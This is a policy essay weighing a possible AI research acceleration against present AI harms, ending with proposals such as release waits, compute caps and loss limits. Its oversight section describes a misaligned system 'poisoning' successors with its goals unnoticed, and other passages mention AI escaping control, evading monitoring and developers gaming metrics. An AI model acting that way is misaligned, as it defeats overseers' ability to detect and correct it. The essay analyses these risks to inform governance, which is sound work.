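Some of AI's social harms are also well documented. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes criminals using AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and sexual images made without the subject's consent. Security analyses by AI companies show that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. In experiments, AI-written text can be as persuasive as text written by people.

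Researchers know much less about how common these harms are. Bengio and colleagues say that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-assisted crime remain limited. Persuasion experiments measure how a text affects people who read it, so they are a poor guide to elections, where most people scroll past. The harms exist, but nobody can yet reliably estimate their total to compare it with the risks of an acceleration.

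### Less time to adjust

None of these effects depends on AI research getting faster. The argument that acceleration matters more is largely that people might cope with a change spread over thirty years but would be overwhelmed if it happened in three.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine that everything from 1925 to 2025 had happened in ten years. The Manhattan Project would have begun three months before the bombing of Hiroshima. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

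This version speeds up politicians along with inventions, which is unrealistic. Faster work by physicists would not have made Soviet ships sail faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a better comparison. In theirs, technology advances at its historical pace, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, so people face the same decisions with a tenth of the time to learn about them. Some institutions also keep fixed schedules. For example, US regulators met to consider the Pfizer–BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the law required 15 days' public notice.

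The payroll data show that firms have so far adjusted mainly by hiring less, which is hard on beginners but leaves most existing workers in their jobs. Shrinking a workforce this way takes time. Suppose that an occupation has to shrink by half and that 10% of its workers leave each year anyway. A firm that stopped hiring would reach the target in about six and a half years without dismissing anyone. If the same change took eight months, only about 7% of the workers would have left by then, and the firm would have to dismiss another 43%. Retraining schemes and unemployment insurance would then have to support many more people at the same time.

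Chan and colleagues add that a fast pace leaves less time to avoid a danger in the first place. Governments might agree not to develop a particular technology, but they need time to notice it, understand it and negotiate.

### Defences that lag behind threats

AI may also speed up attacks more than defence. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could help design both, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while a vaccine needs people to manufacture it, transport it and give it to one person at a time.

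Suppose that designing a virus or a vaccine takes a year, and that making and distributing the vaccine takes six months more. If AI cut both design times to a week, a vaccine would arrive after about six months instead of eighteen, which would improve protection against any single virus. But an attacker could now design about fifty viruses a year, and factories would make vaccines no faster than before. The risk would depend on how many people would attempt such an attack and how well developers prevent misuse of their systems. It would also depend on timing, since a model capable of helping an attacker might arrive before its safeguards do.

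Chan and colleagues expect attackers and defenders to be more evenly matched in computing, where both can work at the speed of AI. The backlog of unrepaired flaws from Project Glasswing suggests that this is too hopeful, at least for now. Many organisations also take months to install available repairs.

### Weaker human oversight

Faster research could weaken oversight because the number of people checking it would not grow with the amount of work. In August 2026, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 days for every human workday. If a person needs an hour to review each day of agent work, the review takes about three hours of every human workday. With ten times as many agents, it would take 31 hours. The company would then have to check a small sample or rely on other AI systems to check the work. Chan and colleagues regard reliable oversight by AI as an unsolved problem and note that recent systems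 have become harder to oversee.

People would lose skill as well as time, because researchers who no longer run experiments gradually become worse at recognising suspicious ones. Chan and colleagues warn that a system with harmful goals could then "poison" its successors, for instance by training the next system to have the same goals. At today's pace, a company might have months to discover this before the next generation of systems takes over the work, but in a rapid acceleration several generations might pass before the company found out.

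Acceleration could also help with safety, since AI systems can do safety research. That research might not keep up, though, because it is much harder to write a test for a system's honesty than for the speed of a training program.

### Power in the hands of whoever leads

Companies and states limit one another's power partly because none is far ahead. Chan and colleagues argue that these checks work only while no one can think and act far more effectively than everyone else. They cite a May 2026 estimate that freely available models trail the best private ones by four months.

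A constant lag in time becomes a larger gap in efficiency as progress speeds up. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a leader four months ahead is about 1.4 times as efficient as its closest follower. At ten times that pace, a four-month lead would make it about 39 times as efficient. A follower with the same feedback loop would reach the leader's level four months later, but by then the leader might have broken into rivals' computers or gained a military advantage. If the leader also kept its best systems secret, followers would have less to copy and the lag could grow.

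Automation could also remove an older check on power, which is that rulers depend on soldiers, police and officials who may refuse orders. Chan and colleagues point out that automating key state functions could reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs. This danger would develop more slowly than a sudden military lead, and it could arise through ordinary adoption of AI without any acceleration of research.

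Some optimists hope to leave such problems to future AI systems that are very capable and reliably act in humanity's interest. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that some problems will arrive before those systems do, and that some solutions have to come early. For example, companies and states might agree to share power while nobody knows who will win, but a clear winner would have little reason to sign.

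### What speed could bring forward

The same speed would bring benefits sooner. Chan and colleagues mention medical cures and new kinds of manufacturing, which might arrive years or decades earlier. If a disease kills a million people a year, a cure that comes ten years sooner would save ten million lives. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn about rapid progress but explicitly decline to argue that it would be worse than progress at the usual pace.

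Chan and colleagues expect slower AI progress to deliver many of these benefits eventually, whereas a loss of human control might be permanent. This argument favours caution for humanity as a whole, but it is less persuasive to someone who is ill now and for whom a cure in 2050 would come too late. The benefits also depend more on laboratories, trials and factories than some of the dangers do, so a fast explosion in software could bring risks forward more than cures.

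### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that faster invention would not transform society at the same speed. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, "normal" means that AI will change society through the same slow process as earlier technologies and that people can remain in control of it. It does not mean minor, since the essay compares AI with electricity and the internet.

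Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing new methods from developing useful products, from people and firms adopting those products, and from reorganising work and law around them. Faster AI research speeds up invention directly but speeds up the later stages much less. When factory owners first replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor, they gained little. The large gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers. A hospital that wants AI to make diagnoses likewise has to test it on its own patients, decide who is liable for mistakes and change how its doctors work. Where errors can kill, they expect caution and regulation to slow adoption further, and they think that is right.

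They therefore think a system's power depends on the access and authority people give it as well as on its intelligence, so firms can limit its permissions, audit its actions and keep a way to shut it down. They expect supervising AI to become a large part of human work. They trust better defences against misuse more than attempts to control who has capable models, because defenders can use the same tools to find and fix weaknesses.

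Narayanan and Kapoor's latest statements extend the argument to AI research itself. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they accept that faster progress is possible on narrow tasks and expect it soon wherever a computer can verify success, but they do not expect it to become broad or explosive. One reason is that new bottlenecks become visible only after developers remove the old ones. For example, few people worried about electricity for data centres until companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on them. They would change their forecast if the obstacles to fully automated research turned out to be easy to remove, in which case they say we "should expect dramatic returns". They acknowledge that their known position could influence their research, and they recruited collaborators who disagreed with them.

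Much of the economic evidence fits their account. According to IO+'s *AI's real labor impact*, Anthropic's research found that AI could in theory do 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but observed use covered only 33%. Use in those occupations could therefore almost triple without any new invention. Adoption so far is also shallow in most firms.

The slow spread of electricity may still be a poor guide to how fast AI will spread, because a motor could not help a factory owner redesign the building. An AI system that could learn a firm's software, rewrite its procedures and train its staff would make itself easier to adopt. Bengio and colleagues report that people have already taken up AI faster than they took up personal computers, with at least 700 million weekly users by early 2026, though probably fewer than 10% of people use it in much of Africa, Asia and Latin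 America. By August, one in five US workers surveyed by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos said that AI did work they had once handed to a colleague or contractor.

Some effects also need very little adoption. A cyberattack needs one capable user, and an escape from human control could begin inside a company that has released nothing, whereas jobs and productivity change only when thousands of firms change how they work. OpenAI's October results in mathematics are a harmless example. They reached the field within weeks, and mathematicians did not have to adopt anything for the problems to be solved. The normal-technology view is therefore most convincing on economic effects and weakest on the dangers that Chan and colleagues care about most.

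### Certain harms and an uncertain acceleration

Another objection is that, even if an acceleration would be serious, real victims should come before possible ones. People lose money to AI scams today, and a graduate who can't find a first job has a problem today. Governments can also learn from harms that are already happening, for example by checking whether losses fall after they introduce a new rule on scams. A policy for an acceleration that hasn't begun provides no such feedback and might prove useless or harmful.

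Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. They think AI progress could plausibly slow, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically before 2030. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that AI's contribution to research was growing but still too small for a self-sustaining acceleration. They add that politics and regulation could slow AI deployment even if the technical conditions were met.

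The objection is strong against anyone who treats an acceleration as settled, but we can be certain that a harm exists without knowing how large it is. The causes of some present effects, including the gap in young people's employment, are also uncertain. An uncertain danger can deserve more attention than a certain one if it is large enough, so the comparison needs to account for both probability and size.

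Estimates of the chance of rapid acceleration vary widely. Erdil gave a 10–20% chance of a rapid feedback loop within three years. Kokotajlo gave roughly even odds of full automation in 2027, and Davidson and Houlden's simulation gave a 60% chance of a large speed-up afterwards. Multiplying the two gives about 30%. These estimates describe different events, but 10–30% is a fair range for informed people who take the possibility seriously. Someone who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts would go lower.

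### How the answer depends on time and probability

Over a short period, ordinary use of AI would add more to economic output than acceleration would, almost regardless of how likely acceleration is. In the table, acceleration starts in two years, takes another two to reach the wider economy, and then adds three percentage points to annual growth. These numbers are only illustrative. The table also includes two rates of gain from ordinary use. The low rate extends the executives' forecast of 0.8% more output in three years. The high rate is 1.5 points a year, from an estimate of AI's effect on US labour productivity that Yotzov and colleagues cite. The last two columns show how probable acceleration would have to be for its expected contribution to equal that of ordinary use.

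| Period | Added output if acceleration happens | Added output from ordinary use, low to high | Break-even probability, low estimate | Break-even probability, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0% | 0.8% to 4.6% | None | None |
| 5 years | 3% | 1.3% to 7.7% | 45% | None |
| 10 years | 19% | 2.7% to 16% | 14% | 83% |

Over three years, an acceleration adds nothing to output, however likely it is, because its gains have not yet reached the economy. Over ten years, a 20% chance of acceleration is enough for its expected contribution to exceed the low estimate for ordinary AI use, but far too little to exceed the high one. If the gains took six years to spread instead of two, as the normal-technology view might suggest, the probability needed to match the low estimate over ten years would rise from 14% to 44%.

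AI's ordinary effects have already arrived in hiring, fraud and everyday chatbot use. Some acceleration has arrived too, if METR is right that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, but it has not yet changed much outside the AI companies and mathematics. Ordinary use is therefore ahead if what matters is which effect comes first, unless a much stronger speed-up occurs before most firms have reorganised.

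It is harder to say which effect depends on the other. In computing, AI is used for a third of the tasks it could feasibly do, so economic change over the next few years could come largely from existing systems. Further change would need better systems, which automated research might supply. A longer period therefore also strengthens the case that faster research would outweigh AI's other effects.

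Even a modest chance of rapid acceleration could outweigh AI's other effects if acceleration raised the risk of catastrophe enough. Only the extra risk from speed counts, because advanced AI might escape control or concentrate power even at the present pace of progress. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an acceleration, and that it would raise the chance of a catastrophe for everyone alive by five percentage points. The added risk is 1%, equivalent in expectation to a catastrophe for about 80 million people. Edlich and Slok's estimate covers far fewer people, 5.8 million workers, and each loses part of a wage rather than their life or all say in the future. If the chance of acceleration is 1% and speed adds only a tenth of a percentage point, the figure falls to about 80,000 people, and fraud, lost jobs and other present harms could reasonably come first.

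Forecasters have begun to estimate the chance of an acceleration, but nobody has measured how much danger the speed itself would add, which matters just as much to the comparison of stakes.

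## What could slow or stop the acceleration from outside

The comparison so far has relied on the last premise in the chain, that nothing outside the research process interferes. Power shortages, wars, laws, nervous investors and the AI companies' own decisions could all slow an acceleration that would otherwise happen. In judging each of them, it helps to ask whether it slows AI research, diffusion or both, how quickly it can take hold, and whether automated research can get round it.

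A shortage of electricity slows both AI-driven research and AI's other effects on society, because the same data centres run experiments and serve customers. Both would be delayed, perhaps without changing which comes first. A rule that delays public release slows only the spread of AI to the public, so it widens the gap between what laboratories have and what society uses. Suppose a company must wait 30 days between finishing a model and releasing it. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the laboratory's systems will be about 9% more efficient than the public's. If research runs ten times as fast, they will be about 2.5 times as efficient.

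A limit on the chips an AI company can use for research would free some of them to serve customers, so ordinary use of AI may spread faster while research slows.

### Electricity, chips and money

Cunningham and colleagues name electricity, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits on computing power. Even a modest slowdown in the rapid growth of computing power would affect research.

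Data centres need power stations and grid connections that take years to build, and many people don't want to live near a data centre. Developers cancelled at least 20 US projects in early 2026 amid local opposition. Unless the company builds elsewhere, a cancellation leaves researchers with less computing capacity later, though it doesn't reduce what they have today. If power shortages cut the growth of experimental compute from 3.5-fold a year to twofold, the square-root rule that Cotra used for Anthropic implies that discoveries would come 24% more slowly than expected after one year and 43% more slowly after two.

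Automated research can offset part of this shortage, because an algorithm that needs half the compute also needs roughly half the electricity. More AI labour could also make up the difference, but it would take 1.75 times as much after one year and about three times as much after two. Neither remedy would help much if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs.

Memory chips are already scarce, but the shortage hurts others more than AI companies. The market research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders take about half of all memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). IDC expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. Many people in poorer countries reach the internet only through a cheap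 phone, so the shortage may slow the spread of AI there more than it slows research.

A war over Taiwan would have a much larger effect, because factories on the island make nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. New supplies could stop within weeks, and replacing the factories would take years. But chips already in data centres would keep working, and their owners could shift more of them to research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of a company that uses 64% of its compute to make AI more capable and 19% to serve customers. If this company stopped serving customers and moved that compute to research, its research compute would rise by only 30%, about as much as it gained every two and a half months before supplies stopped. It would also lose the revenue that paid for its staff and electricity.

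A blockade would therefore slow both research and diffusion. The software feedback loop could keep improving AI quickly on the existing chips only if research labour can replace experiments, and Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on whether it can.

Money could run short even without a war, since spending on AI cannot grow faster than the economy for long. AI investment was 1.4% of US output in early 2026. If that share doubled every year, it would reach about 22% in 2030, roughly the share the US now invests in everything, including houses and roads.

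Investors can also lose confidence within weeks. Anthropic's shares fell below their issue price of $83 within a month of the company's November stock market debut, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A loss of confidence would probably hurt research more than it hurt ordinary use of AI, because serving customers brings in money immediately, while a new training run must be paid for long before it earns anything.

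### What governments have done so far

The US government has mostly intervened when companies release their models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and said that it did not require licensing. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

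The episode shows that a government can act within days when it already has the legal power. But taking a model away from customers does not by itself stop its developer from using it in research. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or don't specify what companies must report. US policy can currently delay public access to a model more easily than it can delay the model's use in developing its successor.

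One recent intervention concerned research itself. In early December, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced no pause, though the companies had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), opposed slowing the research, arguing that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. A pause in cryptography alone would hardly affect the software feedback loop. The agency knew what to ask about because the companies had told the government about their findings.

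China's draft export controls, published in October, would cover 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. Technology that is already public would be exempt. The rules could slow the spread of Chinese AI to foreign firms that want to run it on their own computers, but they would do little to slow research in China or at the leading US companies.

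### Voters and the new Congress

In an October poll, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, AP-NORC, 2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress the following month and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Any bill would still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto.

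Candidates in the midterm elections campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. These complaints concern AI's use and its data centres, not how quickly a company's internal systems improve. Laws passed in response could restrict chatbots in schools or protect workers from dismissal, which would slow adoption but not research. Opposition to data centres affects both adoption and research, and it can work faster than national law because a local council may be able to refuse a building permit.

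In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try to slow AI progress at some point, either because of further accidents or because politicians start to hear about self-improving AI. He worries that they will adopt a badly designed rule if nobody has prepared a better one.

### Calls for a slower pace from inside the companies

Some of the strongest calls to slow AI research have come from people who do it. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AI above a given level of ability is first developed, which, unlike a pause, doesn't require anyone to stop.

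In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. It would also put a speed limit on AI that improves itself and regulate the overall pace of AI development. The speed limit addresses the feedback loop most directly, since companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

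Anthropic waits only 14 days before using a new model in its own research, though it may lengthen the wait. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has also delayed the pretraining of its next generation of models by at least six weeks, until January, and is moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work. These steps slow research at least a little. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). This pause mainly affects the public. It may prevent misuse, but the company can still use an unreleased model in its own research after the 14 days.

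The plan has little support in Washington. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes its own regulation to its advantage, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge has some merit, because audits and risk assessments cost a small company a larger share of its budget than they cost Anthropic. Chan and colleagues, who favour rules of this kind, also warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except a favourite. A waiting period is harder to explain as regulatory capture, because it applies to models that advance the frontier and so mainly restrains the leading companies, including Anthropic.

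### What a 90-day wait would do

The effect of a wait depends on how long each generation of AI systems takes to build the next. If no useful research happens during the wait, it adds 90 days to every generation. In practice, a company would continue its research with older models. The last column of the table assumes that it does, and that research with each model goes half as fast as it would with the model's successor. The whole table assumes that every generation brings the same gain in ability.

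| Generation time with no wait | With a 90-day wait and no research during it | With a 90-day wait and research on older models |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 270 days (1.5 times as long) | 225 days (1.25 times) |
| 90 days | 180 days (2 times) | 135 days (1.5 times) |
| 30 days | 120 days (4 times) | 70 days (2.3 times) |

The wait slows a fast loop much more than a slow one. Training runs can currently take three months or more, as Chan and colleagues note, so today's research is closer to the first two rows. If automation cut the generation time from 180 days to 30, progress would be six times as fast without the wait. With the wait, progress would be 2.25 times as fast if research stopped during the wait, or about 3.2 times as fast if research continued on older models.

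A wait sets a minimum generation time, so it prevents infinite progress but still allows very fast progress. Anthropic's 14-day wait is too short to slow progress much for now, since it would lengthen the three generation times to at most 194, 104 and 44 days.

Companies could reduce the effect of a mandatory wait while still complying with it. They could put more improvements into each generation of models, so that the same progress took fewer generations. If the rule covered only new models, they could also improve the software around an existing one. The rule would have to cover small models too, because a company might train a small, efficient model that was better at research than the larger one it had to leave idle.

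*Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses an alternative from Dwarkesh Patel, under which a company could use a model for AI research only after releasing it to the public. This would tie research to diffusion and remove the gap that a rule on release creates. Mowshowitz fears that the incentives would be too perverse. For example, a company in a hurry to use its best model internally would have a strong reason to release it before it was safe.

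### Capping the chips used for research

Larsen and Dean would limit how companies use their chips instead of imposing a wait. Companies would report how they divide their compute, independent auditors would check the reports, and each company would then shift compute away from research that makes AI more capable. In their illustration, that research's share of compute falls from 64% to 19%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%.

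They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Cutting research's share of compute from 64% to 15% would leave it with less than a quarter of its chips. If the company's total compute kept growing three- to fourfold a year, research compute would return to its old level after 13 to 16 months. By Cotra's rule, the pace of discovery would at first fall by about half if only experiments lost chips, and by about three-quarters if AI researchers also lost the same proportion.

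A cap of this kind changes the comparison between research and ordinary use more than any other proposal here. It slows research immediately and gives customers more than twice as many chips. However, the extra revenue would help the company buy more chips, which would increase the number available for research under the 15% cap.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, consider caps about as good as waits or slightly better, though they expect they might change their minds. A cap works immediately, while a wait has more lasting effects. They would ideally combine the two.

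### OpenAI's limits and Kaplan's objections

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman added that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Under the proposal, companies would need adequate safeguards before passing each limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

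The suggested measure is pretraining loss, the measure of text prediction that Pachocki published in November. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems once their loss fell to about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Because loss also falls when a company finds better algorithms, a limit on loss would account for progress that a limit on training compute would miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who considers loss much better than compute alone for this reason.

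Kaplan welcomed the idea but raised three objections to relying on loss.

- **It misses later training.** GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on Anthropic's capability index, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) points out.
- **Companies could cheat cheaply.** A developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model remained just as capable.
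- **It could make AI more dangerous.** If a rule limited only pretraining, companies would do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks more likely to produce systems with unintended goals. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides some evidence on how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. It compares reasoning models that anyone can download and run. Among those with the same pretraining loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall (95% confidence interval 35–75%). If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a strict limit on loss would cut the index's rise from 14 points a year to about 7. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over, especially since companies under a limit would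 put far more effort into everything it didn't cover.

Kaplan would also track a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up research. Several measures would be harder to game than one. Companies would need a common test, because each now measures loss on its own private code, so their results aren't comparable.

### Competition between companies and countries

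A company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors. Amodei called even Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A 60- to 90-day wait could use up most of such a lead, which may explain why he recommends it for everyone while his own company waits 14 days. Constantin notes that the day before Amodei announced the delay, Google DeepMind had attributed progress in its Gemini models to self-improvement.

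Companies do sometimes stop, though. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, which Altman and Brockman said came "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. If a steadier pace prevents accidents, it may lose less time than it seems to. Accidents can also slow development themselves, including at rival companies, which can't ignore an accident if they might have the next one.

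Competition with China is the most common reason for refusing to slow down. Parrack thinks the US could slow down without falling behind, because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and a leading US company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. He estimates that the US company can therefore do research about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of 3.5. It could match its rival's pace with much less than its full compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

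China could weaken this argument by pooling its chips. If four US companies split US compute equally and China gave all of its compute to one project, each US company would still have 2.25 times as much as the Chinese project and, by the same rule, work 1.5 times as fast. But that lead would disappear if export controls failed or if China copied US discoveries. More hopefully, Lifland and colleagues argue that if Chinese companies learn from US models and steal US algorithms, slower US progress would leave them less to learn and steal.

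An agreement between the US and Chinese governments would be a firmer basis than either argument. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. The hotline can help contain an accident, but it doesn't limit anyone's research.

### Checking what happens inside a laboratory

How well a wait or a cap works depends on how well auditors can check compliance. Companies use AI for research inside private data centres, and outsiders see no results until a company releases a product. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every rule short of switching off the chips requires auditors to know how a company uses its compute. Otherwise, a company that promised to wait 90 days could run the new model on unmonitored chips.

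Some of the necessary access already exists. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have much the same access as employees, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps for the whole industry, according to Amodei. Chan and colleagues compare such arrangements with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps inspectors at power stations. An AI inspector's job is harder in one respect, because a research program can look much like other work on the same chips, while a reactor is difficult to hide.

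In early December 2026, a California state senator introduced the first detailed bill to combine a cap on research compute with a waiting period. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who have advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27* but find serious gaps. The bill would cover only models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, and Lifland and colleagues think a new model below that threshold could already be better than the older, larger ones that a company would be allowed to use. Start-ups could also do research with the leading companies' newest models and sell those companies the results. The bill leaves blank the size of the cap and the length of the wait.

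The proposed law's timetable may be its largest problem. The cap and the wait would start on 1 April 2027, which is very fast for a law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions with Treebeard, Tolkien's giant tree-like creature, who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Independent checks of companies' compute reports would not become compulsory until October 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers is May 2027, and his co-authors' medians are later that year. On Kokotajlo's date, companies would report on their own compliance for more than a year after the event the law was meant to delay.
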